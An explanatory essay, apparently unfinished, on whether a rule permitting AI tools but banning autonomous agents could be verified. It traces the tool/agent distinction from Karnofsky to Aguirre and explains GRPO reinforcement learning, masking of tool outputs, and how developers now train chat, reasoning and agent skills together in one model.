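# The shared training of AI tools and AI agents, and why it makes a tools-only rule hard to verify

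## What must an inspector tell apart if tools are allowed and agents banned?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk distinguish tools from agents by how much the system does on its own. A tool answers or advises while a person decides and acts. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. For example, a chatbot that explains a tax form is a tool, because the user still fills in the form. A system that files the return through a web browser while the user is away is an agent.

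Some people who expect AI to become very capable think agents would carry most of the danger, because an agent acts on its calculations without a person in between. They favour a tools-only rule, meaning any law or agreement that permits tools and bans autonomous general agents ("general" meaning able to take on almost any task). Such a rule needs enforcement, preferably before a banned agent exists. An inspector might therefore visit an AI company some months before a product comes out and be told that the company is building a coding assistant. Whether the inspector can check that statement depends on how the rule defines an agent and exactly what it bans.

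### A tool displays, an agent executes

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularized the distinction between tools and agents, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tool AI* credits him with the term. In May 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making future superhuman AI safe. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

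In Karnofsky's general description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, whereas the agent executes A. Programmers can choose either ending wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

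Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute. In their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he wrote his imagined tool as a few lines of pseudocode. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action and, in its last line, reports the best one. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to make this an agent by adding a main loop that keeps querying the predictor in pursuit of a goal. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered. He was unsure whether a program that could only send packets of data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human.

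An inspector in that world could easily tell a tool from an agent by reading the last line of the source code, because people would have written the program. Karnofsky did expect people to write it. He told Tallinn he found it hard to imagine trial and error producing a general intelligence, since the learner would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world. Today's general systems are instead neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (the weights) that a training process adjusts, partly by trial and error. The weights contain no line that says "report" or "execute". Whether an output is displayed or executed is now largely decided in ordinary software around the network.

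Karnofsky also left room for a gradual crossing. A tool might need more data than it has, and fetching data is itself an action. His answer was that the tool could propose what to collect and a person could approve it, and that developers could later drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. That is sensible engineering, and no single dropped step turns the tool into an agent. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, recognised the pattern from daily work: write something that answers the question, and when it answers reliably, give it the power to act. (The essayist Gwern makes a general case for this drift in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.)

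### What Aguirre would permit and prohibit

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is a more recent and much more detailed proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It treats autonomy, or independence of action, as a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, and adds generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). It places the danger in systems that are high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task. A question-answering "oracle" would be general and highly intelligent but passive. Full artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would have all three properties at or above the level of top human experts.

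Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for the systems that should remain, and the term covers more than Karnofsky's tools. His examples include advanced coding assistants, AI-powered research tools, data analysis platforms and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". All of them are meant to stay under human control, with people centrally involved in the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, its developer should supply a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. An inspector enforcing this version cannot simply look for signs of agency, because a narrow agent with good guarantees would pass.

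In an appendix, Aguirre sorts systems into five risk tiers. A "safety case" here means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set bounds.

| Tier | Systems | Requirement before training | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
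| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus specifications such as a non-removable kill switch |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds a cap on computation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

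The only outright ban in the table is the cap on computation. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre wants the "Gates" closed to full AGI as well as to superintelligence, but below the cap he relies on advance approval and strict liability, which holds developers responsible for harm whether or not anyone proves fault. He hopes companies will then decline to build full AGI until they can make it safe. A rule that banned RT-3 outright would be a full tools-only rule, and it would need a more precise definition of autonomy than he gives.

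He defines a system as having strong autonomy if it can perform, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots qualify, but image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not. His liability scheme describes the opposite, a "passive" system, which must be very limited in its ability to act or to carry out complex multistep tasks "even under modest modification". He gives figures for the computation limits, but for autonomy he doesn't set a number of steps, a test or a passing score. He leaves it to company consortia, working with nonprofits and government agencies, to develop the standards. He acknowledges that prohibitions need crisp definitions and practical verification, and that for AGI "hard lines and definitions here are more difficult".

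These definitions depend heavily on the words "easily" and "modest". Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a non-example of strong autonomy, but in the same essay he notes that large language models "can be made agents via wrappers". Both statements can be true if a wrapped GPT-4 was too unreliable to be left alone, and Aguirre does think that general AI has stayed tool-like largely because it lacked competence. His own arithmetic shows how much small gains in reliability matter. If a task takes 20 steps and each must go right, a system that succeeds at 97 percent of steps finishes the task only about half the time (0.97 to the 20th power is 0.54). At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 98 percent of the time. So a model can move from his non-examples to his examples by becoming more accurate, which every tool developer is also trying to achieve.

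### Model, deployed system, training run

Aguirre and most laws refer to "systems". But a ban could apply to any of three objects, and an inspector would look for different evidence depending on which one it was.

The model is the trained network itself. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes it as text in, text out. By its account, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, and it answers one prompt and stops. The model can write a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, but the harness has to carry the request out. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

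The deployed system that a user meets is the model plus its harness, the software around the model, and what it can do depends on both. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University, cites the results of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a test of short programming problems. The model got 48.1 percent right when it answered in the ordinary way. Software that let it work iteratively in a loop raised its score to 95.1 percent, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single try.

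The training run is the process that produces the weights. It usually begins with pre-training, typically the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate chosen example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When those attempts involve actions, the model needs an environment to interact with, made up of the task, the tools and the scoring program. Hugging Face notes that harnesses are also used during training, where they run many such attempts in parallel and feed the results back to update the model.

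The same model can be deployed as a tool or as an agent without retraining. Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers a single model to chat subscribers, outside developers and users of Claude Code, the company's coding product. Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a chat with no tools attached and asks why a test fails. The model writes an explanation and the programmer makes the repair, so the model is being used as a tool. If the programmer instead opens Claude Code and types "fix the failing tests", the model might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic explains that without tools, Claude "can only respond with text", and its glossary says that tools let Claude Code "act, not just advise". The company also says Fable 5.2 can run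 loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as the last line of a program. In Claude Code it is a user setting, and a keystroke moves the product along the spectrum between the two. In plan mode, the model explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files. In manual mode, it asks before each file edit or shell command. In auto mode, it acts without asking the user, while a separate classifier program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions.

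Plan mode is hard to classify. A person decides whether to adopt the plan, so the product is a tool. But to write a decent plan, the model has to take many actions in a loop, searching the project, opening files and choosing what to look at next. Interconnects' *The AI agent spectrum*, which Nathan Lambert wrote as companies were preparing for agents in 2025, describes a range of systems between a chatbot and a full agent. His scale starts with a model that has one search tool, then moves through several tools, several models working together and loops of repeated model calls, up to free use of a screen or command line. He expected that people would soon stop calling basic tool use an agent. Lawmakers have to choose where on such a scale the ban begins, and an inspector can only apply their choice.

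If the ban covers deployed systems, the inspector examines which tools the harness offers, which actions need approval, and how long it may run. Liu recommends that regulators govern the harness in its own right, which seems workable for a product that a company hosts on its own computers. Inspecting the harness is much less useful once others hold the weights, since they can write a different one. It also happens only after the capable model exists.

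Under a ban on models, the inspector must determine what the weights could do in any harness that someone could readily build. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" suggests this reading. The ban would then apply equally to the chat and coding versions of Fable 5.2, because both use the same weights. The inspector would have to get the evidence by testing a finished model, which the developer would already have.

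A ban on training runs would let the inspector act sooner. Aguirre favors this because once a developer has built an expensive system, there is enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. But his RT-3 tier shows the difficulty, since it calls for approval before training based on properties that the AI will have only afterwards. A developer can state the planned computation in advance, but an inspector can predict autonomy only if something in the run indicates it.

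### What would count as evidence

Verification means that someone other than the developer establishes whether the developer is following a rule, using evidence the developer cannot easily fake. For training, the evidence could be any training feature, meaning anything about a run that an inspector could in principle observe, such as its data, rewards, code, length or computing load. Aguirre mentions "attested training", in which a run yields cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model. Even if that worked perfectly and the developer hid nothing, an inspector who knew exactly what happened in the run would still have to determine whether it was making a tool or an agent.

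An inspector can wrongly flag a permitted tool as an agent, which is a false positive, or wrongly pass a banned agent as a tool, which is a false negative. If F is the feature that triggers a flag, the false positive rate is the probability that a tool has F, and the false negative rate is the probability that an agent lacks F. With too many false positives, the rule ends up banning the products it was written to protect. A false negative may matter more, since a single one could lead to the release of a banned system with the inspector's approval.

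As an invented example, suppose inspectors examine 100 training runs, of which 90 are making tools and 10 are making agents. A certain kind of training exercise appears in all 10 agent runs and in 60 of the tool runs. Flagging every run that contains the exercise catches all the agents, but 60 of the 70 flagged runs are legal. Flagging only the runs that use it heavily might cut the wrongly flagged tools to 6, but it might also miss 6 of the 10 agents. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other, because both kinds of training use the exercise.

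This suggests a test. A training feature separates the two classes only if agents need it and useful tools do not.

The feature must be one that agents need, not just one they usually have, because developers will know what inspectors look for, and one who wants to build an agent covertly will leave out whatever can be left out. Need also comes in degrees. If agents without the feature cost ten times as much, an inspector could still learn something from its absence, though less each year if the cost keeps falling. The tools that do without the feature must also be useful. Anyone can train a model that lacks a given feature, but the product has to remain something like the coding assistants and research tools that Aguirre promises people will keep.

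An inspector needs a sign that agents require and tools don't. Pre-training fails this test because both today's agents and ordinary chatbots are built on it, so an inspector who flagged it would flag the whole industry. A folder of training code named "autonomous-agent" also fails, because neither tools nor agents need a folder with that name, and the developer can rename it in a second.

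## How does the same training loop produce answers, tool calls and long tasks?

Reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for signs of an agent, because it is the stage in which a model learns by trying things. The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Once every attempt has a score, the training code adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the better attempts slightly more probable and those in the worse attempts slightly less probable. It then repeats this on the next task with the adjusted model.

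An attempt can be almost anything that ends in a score, from answering an arithmetic question in one line to working on a software project for several hours. Because developers use the same loop for short answers and long tasks, an inspector who reads the training code may not be able to tell which kind of product is coming.

### The objective, with four attempts

A widely used version of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a rule for choosing the next token from the text so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its technical report on a model that went through reasoning, agent and general training in a single GRPO stage. The training code searches for weights θ that make this quantity as large as possible:

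$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{J_{i,t}}{G\,L_i}\right]
$$

Here $J_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token:

$$
J_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over task prompts $q$ and over the attempts at each one.
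- $o_1,\dots,o_G$ are the $G$ attempts at one prompt. Attempt $o_i$ has $L_i$ tokens, and $o_{i,t}$ is its token number $t$.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the slightly older copy that wrote the attempts.
- $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $o_{i,t}$, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ gave it.
- $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the advantage. If attempt $i$ earned reward $R_i$, then $\hat{A}_{i,t}=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$, which is the same number for every token in the attempt.
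- "clip" moves $r_{i,t}$ to the nearest value between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer chooses.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a programming problem, and only the first and last pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting their mean, 0.5, gives advantages of +0.5, -0.5, -0.5 and +0.5. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage, so any pointless comments in the passing programs get +0.5, and the lines that were fine in the failing programs get -0.5.

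The clipping keeps each update small. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a passing program had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the token's term 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Raising it to 0.13 still gives 0.6, so this attempt contributes nothing to raising the probability beyond 0.12. If all four programs had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the task from the group.

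### The same arithmetic with dozens of tool calls

Now suppose the task is to fix a bug in a large software project, and the model works in a loop, as it does in Claude Code, until it stops or reaches a limit. The full record of an attempt, including the tool results, is called a trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, cites one setup for this kind of task in which trajectories averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

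If four of these trajectories end with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are again +0.5, -0.5, -0.5 and +0.5. Each $o_i$ is now a longer string that includes commands, but nothing else in the formula needs to change. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the objective is the same whether a trajectory is described as a few dozen large actions (turns) or many thousands of small ones (tokens). The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

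Software for this kind of training has the same structure. Prime Intellect's *environment model* describes a training library in which the class for ordinary question answering is the multi-turn class with the maximum number of turns set to 1. A developer adds tools by supplying a list of Python functions, and another class handles tools that must keep state between calls, such as an open sandbox (an isolated computer in which the model's commands run). In every case, the trainer receives scored attempts, computes advantages and updates the weights with GRPO. An inspector comparing the settings for a quiz with those for a text-based game might find that the only relevant difference in the loop is the maximum number of turns.

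Developers can train a model inside a finished agent product. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system that runs an unmodified coding-agent harness and places a proxy between it and the model. The proxy records the tokens, their probabilities and which ones the model wrote. The trainer uses those records and the final scores. Only the sandbox layer is specific to the harness.

### Why the training code ignores tool results

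That marker is necessary because a trajectory mixes the model's writing with text from tools. Lambert explains in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the output of each tool call goes into the same stream of tokens as the model's own writing, and the model continues from there. If the training code treated all these tokens alike, it would raise the model's probability of writing the search engine's words whenever a search led to a right answer.

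The usual remedy is a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each token that the model wrote and a 0 for each token that came from elsewhere. The training code multiplies each token's contribution by its mask value. Masked text still sits in the model's context, so the model can read a search result and act on it. The reason for the mask also follows from the mathematics. Write $a_t$ for the model's output at turn $t$, $h_t$ for everything before it, and $o_{t+1}$ for the environment's response. Leaving aside the choice of task, the log-probability of a trajectory τ is

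$$
\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t \log P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).
$$

The second sum does not contain θ. Changing the weights can't change how a search engine responds to a given query, so the update should include only the model's own tokens.

Mistakes in masking harm training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a model to query databases, warns that without the mask the model would learn to recite the rows of particular databases. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports sudden large updates when the environment produces unexpected text. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) tells engineers to build the mask piece by piece as the trajectory grows, and to have the code stop with an error if the mask and the text differ in length.

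For an inspector, zeros in the middle of a trajectory would be decent evidence that the run involves tools, but they wouldn't distinguish an agent from a chatbot that looks things up before answering, which needs them too. Masks in general are common because developers also mask the user's prompt. Masking tool results isn't always necessary, either. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, masking the computer's responses in one version of each model but not the other, and then gave both versions the same GRPO training. On 89 unfamiliar command-line tasks, the smaller model solved 7.2 percent in a single try after unmasked fine-tuning, against 5.6 percent after the standard masked kind. With unmasked fine-tuning, the larger model did slightly worse in a single try but solved more tasks when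 given 16 tries. The GRPO stage kept the usual mask, so the study shows that a developer can drop the mask from an earlier stage and still get a working agent, but not that reinforcement learning can do without one.

### One linked list under three prompts

An appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* pairs the same programming exercise with three different system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede the user's message). The exercise is "Given a linked list, swap every two adjacent nodes and return its head". A linked list is a chain of items, each pointing to the next, so a correct program turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 1, 4, 3.

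| | Reasoning only | Tool calls | Tool calls inside reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reason first, then give a correct Python program | Run Python code through an interpreter, using a fixed format for calls | Run code during the reasoning, up to 20 times, but not in the final answer |
| What the model writes | Reasoning, then the answer | Several tool calls, then the answer | Reasoning mixed with several tool calls, then the answer |
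| Other software needed during the attempt | None | Python interpreter | Python interpreter |

DeepSeek used these prompts to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote a third prompt that asked for both together, and the model sometimes did both. GRPO can learn from occasional success. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets -0.125.

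An inspector could see differences between the three versions. The second and third include descriptions of the available tools, a format for calling them and a running interpreter, which in the second prompt stops any execution after 120 seconds. Their records also contain interpreter output, which the mask covers. But the exercise is the same in all three, and the same tests could score the final program. The advantage and the update would then be calculated from the score in the same way.

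The third version looks most like agent training, since the model decides when to run code, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to 20 rounds. But the user receives only a program and an explanation, so the product is a tool by the definitions used here. It is probably a better tool than the first version would produce, because the model has run its code before giving it to the user.

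### What gets harder as attempts get longer

Longer attempts do cause problems that short ones mostly avoid. One is sparse reward, where a single score has to cover many decisions. In Zhang's survey, an attempt at a grade-school math problem takes 200 to 800 tokens and a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more, all in one turn. Repairing software takes 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and operating a desktop computer can take a million. The ranges overlap, since buying something on a simulated shopping site takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, often less than one hard math answer.

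When one score covers so many decisions, it is hard to tell which ones mattered, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a 64-turn repair fails because of one bad command at turn 3. GRPO gives -0.5 to that command and to the 61 sensible turns that followed. These errors tend to cancel over many attempts, because sensible commands also appear in successful repairs, but long attempts take a lot of compute to collect. Zhang's survey cites experiments in which agents trained this way fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe behavior, but it treats this as one observed failure, not a general law.

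Researchers have responded with methods that estimate credit for smaller pieces of an attempt. One method for mathematics, VinePPO, stops partway through a solution, generates several continuations from that point and checks how many reach the right answer. Restarting a mathematics solution is easy because it only requires feeding the same text back into the model. Restarting halfway through an agent's task would also require restoring the files, web pages and databases to their state at that moment. Another approach compares different actions that the model took from the same situation, which works only if situations recur. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that this approach improved individual moves in FrozenLake, a simple game. On multi-turn programming tasks, matching situations were hard to find, and the trained model did not consistently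 choose better individual steps than the original model.

Training also becomes less stable. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tool tasks. One model's success rate abruptly fell to almost zero. The markers that open a tool call and close a message had become so probable that the model produced little else. The researchers think it still had the ability to use tools, because it performed relatively well when they changed the format. Fine-tuning it on examples of tool use beforehand prevented the collapse, but the other model still collapsed occasionally after the same fine-tuning.

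Problems outside the model can also disrupt training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, attributes most of the harmful trajectories to problems such as temporary service failures, inconsistent tool responses and repeated invalid calls. An attempt might score high or low for reasons unrelated to the model's choices, and GRPO has no way to separate those reasons from the choices themselves.

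Some remedies that look specific to agents also apply to simpler tasks. Lambert describes training runs for command-line agents that often collapsed after 300 steps, largely because the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same mismatch and adds a correction to the GRPO formula. The training code leaves out an attempt if it scored below the group's average and the two sets of probabilities differ too much. The mismatch can also occur in training on single-answer mathematics, so finding the correction in a company's code would not show that the company was training an agent.

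Finally, long attempts can overflow the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning while tool results come in, but discards it when the user sends a new message. Its successor, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps all of its reasoning throughout a conversation that involves tools and discards old reasoning in ordinary chat. The code makes this choice based on whether tools are present, so it treats a chatbot with a search function the same way as an agent, and an inspector couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

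### Is there an agent algorithm to find?

Ren and colleagues have written an algorithm specifically for agents. It passes credit from turn to turn before dividing it among the tokens within each turn. They had noticed that in a typical trajectory from one run, about 90 percent of the variation in a learned estimate of how well the task was going occurred between turns. An inspector who found this algorithm in a training run could reasonably conclude that the developer cares about tasks with many turns.

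That still fails the test from the previous section, which requires that agents need the feature and useful tools don't. Agents can do without it, because DeepSeek trained on agent tasks with GRPO and used GRPO again, at similar settings, for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. Tools can benefit from it, because Ren and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included searching for information, which research assistants do often. The method's formulas also work for an attempt with only one turn, treating the entire answer as that turn.

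Credit assignment methods in general don't divide neatly between reasoning and agents either. Of the 56 that Zhang counts as central, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or a mixture, and 4 are for groups of agents. Zhang describes the differences between reasoning and agent training as "tendencies, not defining binaries", which seems right. Current practice also suggests that companies find the algorithm less interesting than the environments. Lambert notes that the report on Kimi K3, a large open model from July 2026, has one sentence on its reinforcement learning algorithm and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes.

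### Does reinforcement learning make something an agent?

Training a system with reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the system is an agent, although textbooks have called the products of this training "agents" for decades. The name was in use by 1995, well before modern neural networks, so nobody chose it after studying whether this kind of training makes a network plan or pursue goals. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to the name and compares using it to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal" before finishing the investigation. Turner would call the trained system a policy until someone has evidence of how it works inside.

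Turner does list some reasons to suspect a connection between reinforcement learning and goal-directed behavior. Reinforcement learning works well on video games and robotics, which require sustained action. It can strengthen behavior that no person could demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Many versions of it also let the model's present behavior shape its future training data. Turner considers each of these weak evidence, but overall he leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning does tie a model's existing abilities together into the pursuit of goals. He also warns that a model isn't safe just because it has only had pre-training.

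A reviewer of the post replied that Turner has a point but takes it too far. One of the reviewer's definitions of an agent is a system that pursues a goal effectively in many unfamiliar environments. A trained policy can fall short of this definition because it is useless outside the environment it learned in. Still, the reviewer calls the relation between agency and reinforcement learning "pretty direct".

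Turner is right about the word "agency", but inspectors can accept his argument and still do their work. A tools-only rule is about what a system does over many steps, so inspectors need something that correlates with that behavior, not a definition of agency. The correlate can be imperfect, just as a smoke detector is useful even though some fires produce very little smoke. But like a smoke detector in a building where every kitchen is smoky all day, it would be useless if permitted tools routinely showed the same signal.

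The previous section's invented example had 100 training runs, 10 for agents and 90 for tools. Suppose all 10 agent runs use multi-turn reinforcement learning with tools. How much an inspector learns from finding this method in a run then depends on how often companies also use it to train tools. If 5 of the tool runs use it, finding it raises the chance that the run is making an agent from 10 percent to 67 percent (10 out of 15), which would justify a closer look. If 80 of the tool runs use it, the chance rises only to 11 percent (10 out of 90), and the inspector learns almost nothing.

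## Are chat and reasoning models still trained separately from agents?

In 2024, companies seldom used multi-turn reinforcement learning with tools to train chatbots, so an inspector who found it in a training run would have had good reason to suspect that the company was building an agent. By late 2026, many of the developers that publish their methods were combining chat, reasoning and agent training in a single model. Some of them still train separate models as an intermediate step, and one of those might look like the tool that the rule permits.

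### Separate training until early 2025

Chat models got most of their reinforcement learning from preference training. People compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trained the chat model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Each attempt was one reply, and its score depended only on the conversation.

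Reasoning models came next. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning (RL) to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about the method, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its finished code against tests. This was single-turn RL, in which each attempt is one response, with no test results or other tool output along the way. This method alone raised an early version of R1's score on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

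R1 was a weak agent. DeepSeek reported that it did worse than the company's ordinary chat model at function calling, which means asking other software to run a named function. DeepSeek had also done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. So agent training stayed separate partly for a practical reason that better infrastructure could remove.

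Agents had their own models at the time. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, clicked and typed on websites using a model called Computer-Using Agent. Deep research, which followed in early February, browsed the web for up to half an hour and then wrote a report. It ran on a version of OpenAI's then-unreleased o3 model, trained on tasks that required a browser and Python. An inspector could easily have told R1's training run from Operator's, since only Operator's model had to learn to work a screen.

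However, chat and reasoning training were already becoming less separate. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning included both problems whose answers a program could check and ordinary requests whose answers reward models scored.

### Tool use enters the chat product with o3

OpenAI released the finished o3 in April 2025 as a model for ChatGPT, its general chat product. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o3 and the smaller o4-mini to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In one example, a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's, and the model can search for utility data, write Python code to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors.

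That product is a tool by the definitions used here, because the user gets a forecast and decides what to do about it. But its training is agentic RL, which is reinforcement learning on attempts that span several turns and include tool calls.

OpenAI hasn't published o3's algorithm, but GRPO, described in the previous section, shows how a model can learn when to call a tool without a hand-written rule. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question about last night's football score. In two it searches the web and answers correctly, and in the other two it guesses from memory and gets the score wrong. GRPO gives each attempt that used search an advantage of +0.5, so the tokens that started the search become more probable.

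Now suppose the question is 17 × 6. All four attempts are right, but two searched first, and the developer subtracts 0.1 from those two for unnecessary length. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.95, so the direct answers score +0.05 relative to the mean and the other two score -0.05. After many such tasks, the model tends to search for recent news and to do arithmetic without searching.

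People want this from a chatbot with a search function. It is also a small version of what makes an agent useful, since an agent has to decide at every step whether to act and which tool to use.

### One training stage for reasoning, agents and chat

DeepSeek has published its stages in more detail than OpenAI. Its V3.2 model, from December 2025, began with separate specialists, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists six specialized domains:

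- mathematics
- programming
- general logical reasoning
- general agentic tasks
- agentic coding
- agentic search

DeepSeek also covered writing and general question-answering. Every specialist started from the same pre-trained model and went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. All the domains supported both a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, and a direct mode.

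The specialist models then generated training examples for the final model. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. After training on these examples, the final model performed only marginally below each specialist in that specialist's domain.

DeepSeek then trained the model in a final, single stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning tasks, agent tasks and "human alignment", its term for training on how people want the model to respond. This stage ran for thousands of steps, and DeepSeek reports that it effectively closed the remaining gap with the specialists.

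DeepSeek's reason for merging was that it balances performance across domains and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. All the skills depend on the same weights, so changing the weights for one can damage another. A merged stage tries to maximise a weighted sum, which can be written as

$$
J(\theta)=w_R J_R(\theta)+w_A J_A(\theta)+w_H J_H(\theta),
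$$

where θ is the model's weights, $J_R$, $J_A$ and $J_H$ are its expected scores on reasoning, agent and human-alignment tasks, and each $w$ reflects how much of that kind of task the developer includes. If the developer trained on one kind after another, only one term would count at a time.

Suppose a change to the weights would raise the human-alignment score by 2 points and lower the agent score by 3. In a final stage with only human-alignment tasks, training would push the model toward that change, because the agent score isn't part of the objective. In a merged stage with equal weights, training would push the model away from it, because the change lowers the combined score by 1 point.

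Besides training on different tasks together, DeepSeek used the same types of reward for reasoning and agent tasks: a rule-based check of the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, a model instead graded each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. DeepSeek also turned some ordinary chat questions into training tasks for its search agent. It took these from its existing data for training helpful answers, choosing prompts where a search tool measurably improved the result.

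An inspector watching this stage might see the model solve a competition problem, repair a software project and answer a question about holiday plans within a few minutes. The inspector could count the tasks of each kind, but could not divide the run into a part that produced a chatbot and a part that produced an agent, because every update changed the one model that would do both.

DeepSeek chose to use the mixture for the release it intended for general use. It also made an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with only reasoning data in its reinforcement learning.

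### From Kimi K2 to nine versions of K3

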